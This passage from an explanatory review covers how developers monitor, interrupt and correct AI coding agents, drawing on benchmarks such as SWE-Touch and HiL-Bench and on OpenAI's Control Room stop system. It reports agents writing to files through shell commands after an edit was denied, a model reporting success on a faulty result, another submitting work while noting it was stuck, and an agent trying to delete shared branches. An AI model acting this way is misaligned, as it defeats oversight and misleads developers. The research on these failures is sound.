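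Because Wink doesn't make the agent wait, its corrections can arrive late. In some cases the agent had already recovered, so the correction was redundant. In others, a correction about straying from the instructions led the agent to end its turn and ask the developer what to do, which added to the developer's work.

### How much does a false alarm cost?

A monitor's precision is the share of its alarms that are justified, and its recall is the share of errors needing intervention that it catches. Raising one usually lowers the other. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% precision from the models that detect misbehavior. Gandhi and colleagues also favored caution, warning in their prompt that unnecessary interventions make an agent doubt itself and go in circles.

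Zhao and colleagues argue that catching errors matters more than avoiding false alarms. Two simplified versions of HiSentinel raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors, and they solved 17 and 18 of the 50 tasks, compared with 22 for the full version. The researchers suggest that an agent can often recognize a false alarm as harmless and carry on, whereas nothing stops an error the monitor misses. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because saving intermediate results changed the score by as much.

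Vasudev and colleagues found that a false alarm can cause an agent to fail. Adding a warning to the conversation, without undoing anything, reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to about 35%. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. It would abandon that answer, start an unnecessary search and trigger more warnings.

With a different agent, Qwen3-8B, a crude rule that allowed interventions only after step 5 did about as well as the trained monitor. The agent answered 57% of the questions alone, 54% with the monitor at its best setting, and 53% with the crude rule. It answered 48% when the researchers undid a random 20% of its steps. These were short question-answering runs, so the result doesn't mean that a coding monitor should ignore the first five steps.

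The content of the message may explain some of the disagreement. Vasudev and colleagues' standard warning said only that failure was likely, while HiSentinel's advice usually pointed to a specific problem that the agent could check. But more detailed warnings made MiniMax-M2.1 do even worse, at 25%, so detail is not a reliable safeguard. An agent that easily ignores false alarms may also ignore justified ones. In 37% of the runs that Wink failed to rescue, the agent disregarded the correction, which was the most common reason for failure.

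The harm from a mistaken interruption also depends on whether the monitor redirects the agent or pauses it for a human. An agent can propose the same edit again after a mistaken redirect, but a mistaken pause leaves it waiting and takes up a person's attention. A monitor should therefore need stronger evidence to pause the agent than to redirect it, unless the agent's action could do serious damage.

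Precision on a test set can also mislead. About a quarter of the examples in SWE-Intervene call for an intervention, because the examples were deliberately chosen from important moments. Suppose that only 5% of an agent's actions need one, and that a monitor catches 80% of these while raising a false alarm on 10% of the rest. In 1,000 actions, it would raise 40 justified alarms and 95 false ones.

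### Does the timing itself matter?

Cadence comes closest to testing timing separately. It first checks the agent after five steps. If the run is going well, it gives some advice and lengthens the wait before the next check by two steps, up to 20. If the run is going badly, it discards the proposed action and returns to checking every five steps. Wang, Ye and colleagues kept this way of intervening and replaced the adaptive schedule with fixed ones. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and solved 17% of the 300 tasks without a monitor.

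| Schedule | Tasks solved | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 42.3% | 5.9 |
| Every 3 steps | 45.7% | 12.5 |
| Every 5 steps | 42.0% | 8.0 |
| Every 7 steps | 33.3% | 5.1 |

The adaptive schedule did as well as checking every five steps, with about a quarter fewer checks. Wang, Ye and colleagues emphasize its 9-point advantage over checking every seven steps, which used a similar number of checks. But the advantage depended on the settings. Two other adaptive schedules, with 4.6 and 5.5 checks per task, solved 36% and 37% of tasks, only 3 or 4 points more than the fixed schedule with 5.1 checks. Much of Cadence's success may therefore come from checking slightly more often.

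Every check also delivers advice, so a different schedule changes both the number of messages and their content. Experts who examined 284 failed runs attributed only 8% of the failures to timing, and all of those runs ended before the first check. They attributed half to a wrong diagnosis or poor advice, and the rest to agents that didn't carry out good advice.

Comparing two separate runs of the same task can't settle the question either because, as Varun points out, it doesn't show what a message would have done at a particular moment in one run. Patel and colleagues avoid this problem by restoring failed runs at four different points. But their planner wrote a new plan at each point, so the content changed along with the timing.

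A test of timing alone could work like this:

1. Save a run at the moment when a monitor would first step in, and write one message.
2. Continue several copies of the run, delivering the same message immediately in some, a few steps later in others, and at the next breakpoint in the rest.
3. Continue other copies with no message, and some with a neutral message such as "carry on", to measure the effect of the interruption itself.
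4. Make the agent wait for each message, and check that it arrived at the intended step.
5. Include runs that would have succeeded, to detect the harm from false alarms.

The message would have to remain accurate at every point. For example, "Don't edit this file" makes no sense once the agent has edited it. Huang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in SWE-Shift by scheduling each change before the first action that depended on it in a reference solution. They also warn that two agents may have reached different stages after the same number of actions, so an event such as the first edit may be a better marker than a step count.

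The researchers could then report how often the monitor steps in on runs where the agent would have failed and on runs where it would have succeeded. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) uses both measures for models that help a student solve problems. For coding agents, researchers would need to continue each run several times without sending a message to estimate its chance of success.

Such a test would also have to be large. Detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 40% with reasonable confidence takes about 350 independent runs for each timing, seven times the 50 tasks in HiSentinel's main test. Several continuations of one run provide less evidence than the same number of separate runs, because they share a task and a history.

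## What form should a correction take, and how should the agent resume?

A message explaining what is wrong and why is usually the best way to correct a working agent. A hard stop is safer when the current action could do damage, because it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Changing the files without telling the agent is a weak form of correction. In one benchmark, correct edits by a simulated user did not raise success rates, and mistaken edits lowered them.

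### Who decides when an interruption arrives?

In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, McFarlane (2002) tested four methods of interruption on 36 volunteers. An immediate interruption reaches the person at once, a negotiated one when the person chooses, a mediated one when software judges that the moment is right, and a scheduled one at set times.

The volunteers played a game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch characters jumping from a building. Each character had to bounce in three places to reach safety. In each four-and-a-half-minute round, 59 characters jumped and 80 small matching tasks arrived. A matching task hid the game, which kept running.

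| Method | How matching tasks appeared | Closest way to interrupt an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At once | A hard stop |
| Negotiated | A brief flash announced each task, and the player chose when to open it | A message that lets the agent choose when to switch |
| Mediated | Software held tasks back while several characters were on screen | A harness that holds a message until a breakpoint |
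| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | A review at the end of each stage of a plan |

An ordinary steering message falls between immediate and mediated, since the harness holds it only until the current action ends.

No method was best on every measure.

| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Characters saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Fewest wrong matches | The other three | Immediate |
| Matching tasks completed | Immediate and mediated | Negotiated and scheduled |
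| Promptness on matching tasks | Immediate | Negotiated and scheduled |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |

One participant, for example, saved 80 of 118 characters without interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 each with immediate and mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones.

Players who chose when to do the matching tasks could wait for a lull in the game, but the tasks piled up and some never got done. With scheduled interruptions, players switched less often, but about seven tasks had accumulated by each switch. They had to finish them all before returning to the game, which probably explains why they missed so many characters.

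Mediation did not save reliably more characters than immediate interruption. The software could count the characters on screen exactly, but the count didn't indicate whether one was about to land. Software that estimates how busy a programmer is has even less information.

McFarlane recommends negotiation, or immediate interruption when small differences in promptness matter. But only 17 of the 36 participants liked negotiation best, and 9 ranked it third or last. The experiment also differs from correcting an agent, because the game couldn't pause and was unrelated to the matching tasks, while an agent's work can pause and is what the correction is about.

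The recommendation therefore applies more directly to an agent's questions to a developer than to a developer's corrections. A developer can still give an agent some choice, for instance by writing "Switch to the new library once the tests next pass." But the agent may never make the switch, just as some of the matching tasks were never done. InterruptBench and SWE-Shift delivered changes at points the researchers chose, so they don't show whether agents would choose good times to act on them.

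### Five ways to correct an agent

Suppose an agent is building a booking system and stores every time in the office's local time zone. The developer wanted UTC and notices the problem after the agent has edited six files.

| Form | What the agent keeps | What it loses, or what remains | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering message | The conversation and all its work | The old instructions remain beside the new ones | Most of the work is still useful |
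| Hard stop, then a message | The conversation and finished actions | It may lose an unfinished thought or leave a command half done | The current action is harmful or a waste of time |
| Direct edit | The conversation, plus the developer's exact code | The conversation describes an older version of the file | The fix is easier to type than to describe |
| Return to a checkpoint | Everything before the chosen point | It loses later work, but some side effects remain | A recent wrong turn affected most of what followed |
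| Fresh start | The current files and whatever the new request contains | It loses everything else it had learned | The conversation is full of abandoned plans |

If the six files need only small changes, a steering message is enough. It should cover both the finished work and the work to come, for example, "Store all times in UTC, and convert the six files you've already written." Without the second instruction, the agent might use UTC from the seventh file onward and leave the first six unchanged.

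If the agent is running a script that rewrites existing bookings in local time, the developer should stop it first and explain afterward. If all six files depend on a table designed around local time, going back to the point before the table existed may take less work than converting everything.

A fresh start removes the old instructions. In SWE-Shift, this helped most of the agents tested, at least when they also received a description of the current state. But the agent may have to repeat much of its earlier exploration, so the new request should include any findings that are still valid, such as the cause of a bug or the command that runs the tests.

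Claude Code also offers a middle option between continuing a session and starting a new one. According to Anthropic, a developer can summarize a long debugging session from the midpoint forward and keep the initial instructions intact. This removes clutter, but a bad summary could omit something the agent needs.

### Requests and enforced stops

A steering message is a request that the model may not follow, whereas the harness enforces a hard stop or a denied permission. For example, removing the agent's password for the production database protects it even if the model ignores a message saying "don't touch the production database".

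Denying one action doesn't necessarily prevent its effect. If an edit is denied, the agent may change the same file with a shell command. In the runs Varun studied, some agents apparently did this after the editor tool rejected their edits. To protect a file reliably, the harness has to block every tool that can write to it.

AI companies need enforced stops for their own experiments too. OpenAI's November 2026 statement *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers research work, including agents running in training and evaluation, and works with programs that monitor models for misbehavior.

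凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the mechanism:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job that should stop.
2. The next time the job requests output from a model, the server checks whether it still has permission.
3. The server refuses the request, so the model can't generate anything more.

The servers store permissions for a short time to avoid checking every request from scratch, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse requests by default.

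The main advantage of cutting off the model's output, compared with sending a message, is that it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. But it doesn't by itself end a command that the agent has already started. An agent that takes ten seconds per step could also complete three more steps in 35 seconds. For a developer's own agent, Claude Code's hard stop has the advantage of also cancelling the running command.

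### What can a checkpoint undo?

A checkpoint can restore only some of what an agent changes. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude Code, lists three tools whose changes the software tracks. Two edit ordinary files, and the third edits notebooks (documents that mix code with its output). A program can save several restore points, so if the agent reorganizes a file in one turn and adds tests in the next, the developer can undo the tests and keep the reorganized file.

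| Change made after the checkpoint | Does rewinding undo it? |
|---|---|
| An edit with the agent's editing tools | Yes |
| A file that a shell command deleted, moved or copied | No |
| An edit by a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) | Usually not |
| A developer's edit outside the agent | Not reliably |
| A database change, a commit pushed to a server or a sent email | No |

Anthropic documents the limits on shell commands and subagents. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)*, the manual for another coding agent, describes the same limit on shell commands. The last row comes from an unofficial summary, SkillsMP's *Claude Code Checkpointing and Rewind*, but it follows from how checkpoints work, because restoring a saved copy of some local files can't retrieve a sent email.

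A partial undo can leave a project in a worse state than it was in before or after the full change. Suppose the agent writes a script that renames a database column, runs it with a shell command, and then updates the code to use the new name. Rewinding deletes the script and restores the old code, but the column keeps its new name, so the code refers to a column that no longer exists.

Before rewinding, the developer should ask the agent to list everything it has changed outside the tracked files, because restoring the conversation also removes the agent's record of those changes. The developer can then reverse each one separately, for example by changing a renamed column back to its original name. Some changes can't be reversed. If the agent sent a mistaken email, for example, the best remedy may be to send another one correcting it.

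Committing the project to git before risky work protects against more kinds of damage, because git can restore committed files no matter which tool changed them. But git can't undo changes to databases or other outside systems either.

### What happens when a user edits the agent's code?

*SWE-Touch*, published in August 2026, tests how agents cope when a user changes the code they are working on. The edits in its main experiment are deliberately wrong, so the agent has to notice the conflict and resolve it. The researchers prepared the edits for 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

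1. They ran three models on each task and looked for lines of code that the models had all edited or, failing that, had all read.
2. A separate agent wrote a small, plausible but mistaken edit near those lines. The edits changed seven lines on average.
3. The researchers checked that the edit didn't solve the task. In 150 cases they also confirmed that adding the known correct repair on top of it still failed the tests. In another 42, the correct repair no longer fitted the edited file. The last eight tasks had no suitable edit and used only messages.

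During a run, the software waits until the agent reads or changes the relevant code, then applies the edit and sends a message from a simulated user. The user confidently says the edit is right and asks the agent to build on it. This can happen up to three times, with the user becoming more insistent. If the agent has removed the edit, the software tries to put it back.

| Model | Success alone | Success with conflicting edits | Change in points |
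|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 |

The average loss was 7.7 points. A model's success without edits did not reliably predict the size of its loss. MiniMax M2.7 was third best when it worked alone and second worst with the edits. On two sets of longer tasks, the average losses were 4.9 and 3.4 points. Each set had only 25 tasks, so the results for individual models are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, lost nothing on one set and 10 points on the other.

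#### Did the agents notice?

The study measured whether agents removed or opposed the edits, but an agent may notice an edit and leave it in place because it decides to trust the user.

Language models reviewed 526 runs in which an agent failed with the user's mistaken edits on a task that the agent's model had solved alone. In 63.3% of these runs, the user's mistake was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with a different mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 had revised or removed the edit in 79.3% of its failures, compared with 15.4% for MiniMax M2.5. Some of the 526 runs would probably have failed without the edits too.

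In a separate sample of 90 runs, chosen so that about half had succeeded, agents acted against the final edit in 64 (71.1%), a share that would probably differ in a random sample. Of those 64 runs, 18 still failed.

In one case, a bug made Django, a toolkit for building websites, save a change to the wrong database. The simulated user added a check that skipped every database except the default one. GLM 5.1 then repaired the faulty line and printed the whole file, but left the user's check in place, so the repaired line never ran for the databases that needed it.

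In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 mistook the user's messages for a prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read. It ignored the messages and wrote the correct repair. But it never removed the user's code that came with the messages, so the finished file contained the repair followed by three copies of the mistake.

#### The edit or the message?

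The researchers also tested the message and the edit separately on four models. The table gives the change in success, in points, based on one run of the 200 tasks.

| Model | Message only | Edit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

Most of these differences amount to a few tasks and could be due to chance. The large losses for MiniMax came from the edit, and announcing it did not help. The simulated user gave wrong explanations and urged the agent to keep the mistake, so this result isn't evidence against explaining one's edits.

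Another test used helpful edits, small steps toward the correct repair. Average success across seven models fell by 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points for the same models with conflicting edits. So an edit by someone else doesn't seem to disrupt an agent merely by being unexpected.

The helpful edits didn't help either, which matters more for a developer who wants to correct an agent. This may be because they arrived after the agent had already changed the relevant code and perhaps made the same improvement itself.

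### Why is a silent edit a weak correction?

An edit shows the agent what the developer changed but not why. If a developer changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60 while the agent is working, the agent can't tell from the file whether 60 is a requirement, a temporary experiment or a mistake, or whether other limits should change too. It may also overwrite the new value if it hasn't read the file since the edit. Claude Code reduces that risk by telling the agent that the file has changed.

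In *SWE-Touch*, agents often kept an edit they should have removed. In *SWE-Shift*, GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake and removed a collaborator's valid feature. Training an agent to overrule users would probably improve its results on *SWE-Touch*, because the user is always wrong in the main experiment, but the agent might then override developers who are right.

A message can prevent both mistakes. The developer could write, "I raised the upload limit to 60 seconds because large files were failing. Keep that value, and leave the other limits alone." This identifies the change, gives a reason the agent can check, and sets the scope.

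Developers often change code in the same project as their agents. *SWE-Touch* calculates that 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions contain code changes attributed to the user. Many of these changes may have come between the agent's turns, so the figure doesn't show that developers edited files during the agent's turn in most sessions. Baumann and colleagues found that in most sessions the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it, so the 59.0% probably includes many sessions in which the developer wrote all of it.

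### How should the agent resume?

People resume a task more easily when they have noted their next step and can see a reminder of it. An agent doesn't forget in the same way, but its conversation may no longer match the files. The following procedure is inferred from the research on people and the failures seen in agents, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Before the pause, record the goal, the next step and anything unfinished.
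2. Afterward, list what has changed in the files, the instructions and any outside systems.
3. Read the changed files again, along with code that depends on them.
4. Rerun the tests that cover the changes, and discard older results.
5. Revise the next step if necessary, then continue.

Take the agent that was repairing logins for people with a plus sign in their email address. If the developer stopped it after the edit to email.py, a useful note would be:

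- Goal: people with a plus sign in their address can log in.
- Done: email.py now requires callers to specify whether to keep plus signs.
- Unfinished: login.py still uses the old call, so nobody can log in.
- Next: update login.py, then look for other callers.
- Tests: the last run was before the edit and no longer applies.

If, during the pause, a colleague adds a newsletter form that calls the same function, the agent finds the new file in step 2 and can update it along with login.py. Without that step, the agent might follow its original plan and leave the form broken.

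A hard stop leaves the agent no time to write the note beforehand. But if the harness keeps the conversation, the agent can write it just as well afterward, because the text is still intact. The note is more valuable when the harness is about to compact the conversation, or when a different agent or a person will take over.

#### What do experiments on agents suggest?

The closest test of steps 2 and 3 is the SWE-Shift experiment that told agents about a change and showed them the current state. Scores rose but stayed low, so a developer should still check the result. Some of the gain came from removing the old conversation. The experiment didn't include a note written before the pause, so the value of step 1 for agents is unknown.

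*SWE-Touch* gives some reason to think that what an agent checks matters more than how much it checks. Kimi K2.6 read files more than three times as often as GPT-5.5 after the final edit, but was slightly less likely to oppose the edit (80% of runs, compared with 90%). Among the runs that opposed it, successful and failed runs both had a median of one test command. These comparisons cover only ten runs per model.

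The tests in step 4 should also come from the original request rather than from the current code. In the Django run with three copies of the user's mistake, Claude Opus 4.8 checked its work and found the faulty result, but it treated this as the intended behavior and reported success.

The whole procedure takes time and is often unnecessary. When Patel and colleagues restarted saved runs with no new information, they saw almost no net effect on success. If the files, instructions and conversation haven't changed during the pause, the agent can carry on.

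## When should the agent interrupt the person?

An agent should interrupt its developer when a wrong guess would have serious consequences and it can't find the answer itself. When researchers hid details of a task, agents that asked good questions solved many more tasks, but most models overlooked most of the missing details. Agents often ask for approval too frequently, and people stop reading the requests. Developers were most open to suggestions they hadn't asked for just after finishing something.

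### A question now or rework later

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add quarterly totals to a sales report. The company's financial year starts in April, so the request could mean financial or calendar quarters. Answering a question and then finding their place in their own work would take the developer two minutes. A wrong guess would mean 30 minutes of rework. By Horvitz's expected-utility reasoning, the agent should ask if the chance of guessing wrong is above 2 in 30, or about 7%.

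Asking is less worthwhile if the developer is away, because the agent might wait an hour for a two-minute answer. The agent may also be able to find the answer itself, for example by checking which quarters the company's other reports use. Or it can guess, make the choice easy to change, and mention it in its final report. This avoids an interruption but relies on the developer reading that report.

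Agents interrupt people for several purposes, and silence has a different price in each case.

| Interruption | Example | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question about intent | "Financial or calendar quarters?" | The agent builds the wrong thing |
| Request for approval | "May I delete the old sales table?" | The agent does damage that nobody can undo |
| Progress report | "The totals work. I'm starting on the charts." | The developer knows less, but the work continues |
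| Unasked suggestion | "This function could be simpler." | The code stays as it is |

In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers most wanted check-ins before changes to critical code and when instructions were ambiguous. These check-ins belong in the first two rows.

### Does asking improve the result?

In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster removed details from the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and let agents question a simulated user who had the full report. In one setup, a single agent did the work and decided when to ask. In another, the main agent explored and edited the code while a separate "intent agent" read the record of that work and looked for signs that the report was incomplete. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for Codex users, gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

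| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Details hidden, no questions allowed | 54.8% |
| Details hidden, one agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Details hidden, main agent and intent agent | 69.4% |
| Full description from the start | 70.4% |

The two-agent system asked questions on 69% of the tasks, with about three questions on each. On the tasks where it didn't ask, it solved 77%, and the agent that couldn't ask solved 78%, so the system was good at recognizing when it didn't need to ask. On the tasks where it did ask, these figures imply that success rose from about 44% to 66%.

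Over 500 tasks, that comes to roughly 1,050 questions and 73 more solved tasks, or about 14 questions for each additional success. At 30 seconds per question, the developer spends seven minutes per additional success, which is worthwhile if fixing a failed task would take half an hour. At two minutes per question, the developer spends 28 minutes, and the advantage almost disappears. Whether the agent should ask therefore depends a lot on how much each question disrupts the developer.

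Asking more didn't help. The model Kimi K2.6 asked questions on 87% of the tasks, averaging 8.7, and the two-agent system built on it also solved 69.4%.

The simulated user makes asking look easier than it is. It answers at once, never loses its place in other work and always has the answer, whereas a real developer may not have decided yet. The intent agent may also have helped by giving the main agent a second opinion, so better questions may not account for the whole gap between 61% and 69%.

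### Do agents notice what is missing?

A harder test gave less encouraging results. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. Some gaps were missing values, such as the wording of a required warning. Others were ambiguous or contradictory instructions. Reviewers checked that the agent couldn't fill a gap by searching or by a lucky guess. The agent could put questions to a model standing in for a human colleague, which supplied the answer if a question targeted one of the gaps and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

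The benchmark scores the questions as follows:

Precision = relevant questions / all questions

Recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which are relevant and resolve four of the gaps. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that asks one good question and guesses at the other four gaps also scores poorly, because its recall is low.

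The table gives the results for software tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

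Success falls so steeply partly because the agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 35% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in about 1.5% of attempts. Many ordinary requests probably have fewer gaps, and a real colleague might give a helpful answer to a vague question. Recall is the more useful result, and it suggests that these early 2026 models missed about two thirds or more of what they needed to ask.

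The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of what the researchers classed as its alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Training can improve a model's questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Its precision and recall rose on new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

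### Training a model to ask can make it ask too much

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, trained a model to ask questions and then checked how it handled requests that needed none. Their benchmark, AskBench, turns ordinary exam questions in mathematics, medicine and general reasoning into short conversations. In 400 of them, the researchers removed details that the model needed and listed what was missing. The model could ask for details but had to answer by its third message, and another model played the user and graded the answer. (Another 400 conversations contained false claims for the model to correct.)

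Before training, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 33% of the incomplete questions correctly. It had obtained all the missing details in 21% of the conversations where it gave an answer. Training raised these figures to 62% and 68%. The trained model asked an unnecessary further question in 3% of conversations.

The drawback appeared on a separate set of clear requests. The original model answered all of them without asking anything, while the trained model did so for only 62.5%. The percentages suggest that the set had just eight requests, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the training method makes some drop likely. All the training questions were incomplete, so the model got no practice at recognizing a complete request. It also lost 2 points for answering too early but only 0.8 for asking a pointless question.

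Guessing also often worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 57% of the incomplete questions correctly, although it got all the missing details in only 12% of the conversations. A missing detail is worth asking about only if it would change the answer and the model can't infer it. None of the AskBench tasks involved coding, where an agent can often find what the user left out by reading the codebase.

### Early questions and late discoveries

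An agent often has to start work to find out what it doesn't know, so asking everything at the start, the simplest way to limit interruptions, often fails. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell from 61% to 11% when it could read a database task but couldn't explore the database.

But waiting also causes problems, especially for questions about the goal. Gulati and colleagues, who measured how much late information still helped, also recorded when models asked. They ran 300 sessions of simulated office work in which every request had something missing.

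| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | None | Not given |

GPT-5.2 asked questions in half the sessions, which is not obviously excessive when every request is incomplete, although the paper calls it an "over-clarifier". In the paper's examples, GPT-5.2 asked specific questions, such as which definition of the first quarter to use, while Claude asked broader ones. This is evidence against the paper's suggestion that Claude succeeded more often because it asked better questions. The models may instead have differed in how well they did the work.

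In *Ask or Assume?*, the two-agent system asked 42% of its questions early in the run and 43% in the middle, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it may already have built on a guess. An agent could therefore ask about the goal before it starts, explore briefly, and then ask about any remaining gaps before it makes large changes. After that, it would ask only about things it couldn't have discovered sooner.

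### Why people stop reading approval requests

Approval requests come from the harness's rules, so they can be far more frequent than questions about intent. Claude Code's users accept 93% of its requests, and Anthropic reports that repeated clicking leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

If 93 of every 100 requests were harmless, a careful reader would approve that many, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. To measure fatigue directly, researchers would have to insert requests that a careful developer would refuse and count how many people approved them.

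Research on computer security warnings gives more direct evidence that repetition dulls attention. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at warnings. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetition. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better.

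But people don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings in two web browsers. Users continued past only about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings, but past 70% of its warnings about insecure connections. One plausible reason is that connection warnings are more often false alarms. If so, an agent that asks for approval rarely, and usually with good reason, should get more careful answers.

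The time needed for careful reading also adds up. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to read, a developer who reads them all spends about 83 minutes for each dangerous request they catch. If the harness asked about only the riskiest 50 of those 1,000, and these included the dangerous one, the developer would spend about four minutes.

### Asking less often about more important things

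An agent has most reason to ask before an action that is hard to undo, affects other people or reaches outside the project. An edit to a file under version control usually meets none of these conditions. In an incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to clean up "old branches" (separate lines of work in a project), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Asking "Delete the branches on the server too?" would have both clarified the request and obtained approval.

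It is hard to recognize which actions matter. Varun found that a command's text can fail to show whether it changes a file, and a short, familiar command can have large effects when run in the wrong place. A harness that asks less often therefore needs other protection, such as limits on what the agent can access.

An agent can also batch its questions. If three questions arrive together, the person has to switch attention once instead of three times. While it collects them, the agent can work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answers. But the questions may pile up, which was also a risk with the scheduled interruptions in McFarlane's experiment. The agent should send a batch when it runs out of independent work, even if the batch contains only one question.

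Batching approvals is riskier than batching questions. The developer has to choose an answer to a question such as "Financial or calendar quarters?", but can accept a list of ten commands with one "approve all" button. If nine of the commands run tests and the tenth deletes a table, the developer may approve the deletion without reading it. It would be safer to let the developer approve all test runs in advance and to show the deletion alone. This is inferred from how people treat warnings and hasn't been tested as a design.

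### Suggestions nobody asked for

Suggestions nobody asked for are the easiest interruptions to omit, since the work can continue without them. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether good timing could make such suggestions welcome. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small Python programs, using a different version of a GPT-4 assistant for each. One version responded only to requests. Another, CodeGhost, also sent messages and edited code on its own initiative. The full version, Codellaborator, did the same but had a visible cursor and could attach conversations to particular lines of code.

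| Measure | On request only | CodeGhost | Codellaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Awareness of the assistant's actions (1 to 7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Time to take in each response | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |

Students took in a response faster when the assistant could take the initiative, but they felt more disrupted and didn't reliably finish the tasks sooner. According to the paper's summary, the visible cursor and attached conversations reduced disruption, but the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 could be due to chance.

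The assistant took the initiative 398 times. Students made use of 53% of these interventions, found 12% disruptive, and ignored or didn't notice the other 35%. The results depended on what had triggered the assistant:

- Students engaged with 73% of interventions after they had changed several lines at once, for instance by pasting code.
- They engaged with 69% after writing a comment in the code, although some students had meant the comment only as a note to themselves.
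- They engaged with 67% after running the program.
- They ignored about half of the interventions that came when they had finished a block of code. Many of these messages only acknowledged the work and offered more help.

The assistant also interrupted after 30 seconds without activity, on the assumption that an idle student had attention to spare, but students who stopped typing were often thinking hard.

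In Pu and colleagues' study, debugging accounted for 26% of interactions but only 7% of disruptions. People who have just seen an error message often want help. Pu and colleagues conclude that students were disrupted most while writing code, when 33% of the disruptions occurred, but that stage also accounted for 38% of all interactions, so disruptions weren't unusually common there.

Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, took the idea into real work. Fifteen professional developers completed a five-day study with an assistant in Fleet, a code editor from JetBrains. It offered advice on code quality at three kinds of moments and made 229 offers in total:

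- After a commit, it offered to review the changes. Developers opened 52% of these 155 offers.
- After an unclear request to the editor's AI, it offered guidance. Developers opened 46% of these 35 offers, dismissed 23% and ignored the rest.
- After a developer had declined an AI edit, it offered an explanation or an alternative. Developers opened 31% of these 39 offers and dismissed 62%.

This fits the research on breakpoints, because a commit usually marks the end of a piece of work. But the offers differed in content as well as timing. A developer who has just rejected the AI's edit has a reason to refuse more help, whether or not the offer breaks their concentration, and one participant compared these offers to advertising.

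Opening an offer also doesn't mean accepting the advice. Only 27% of the participants rated the suggestions as reliable, though 66% felt they finished tasks faster. Use also fell, from 18 computers on the first day to 8 on the fifth. Even at the best moment, developers turned down or ignored nearly half of the offers, so a suggestion after a commit should still be easy to dismiss.

### How noticeable should the message be?

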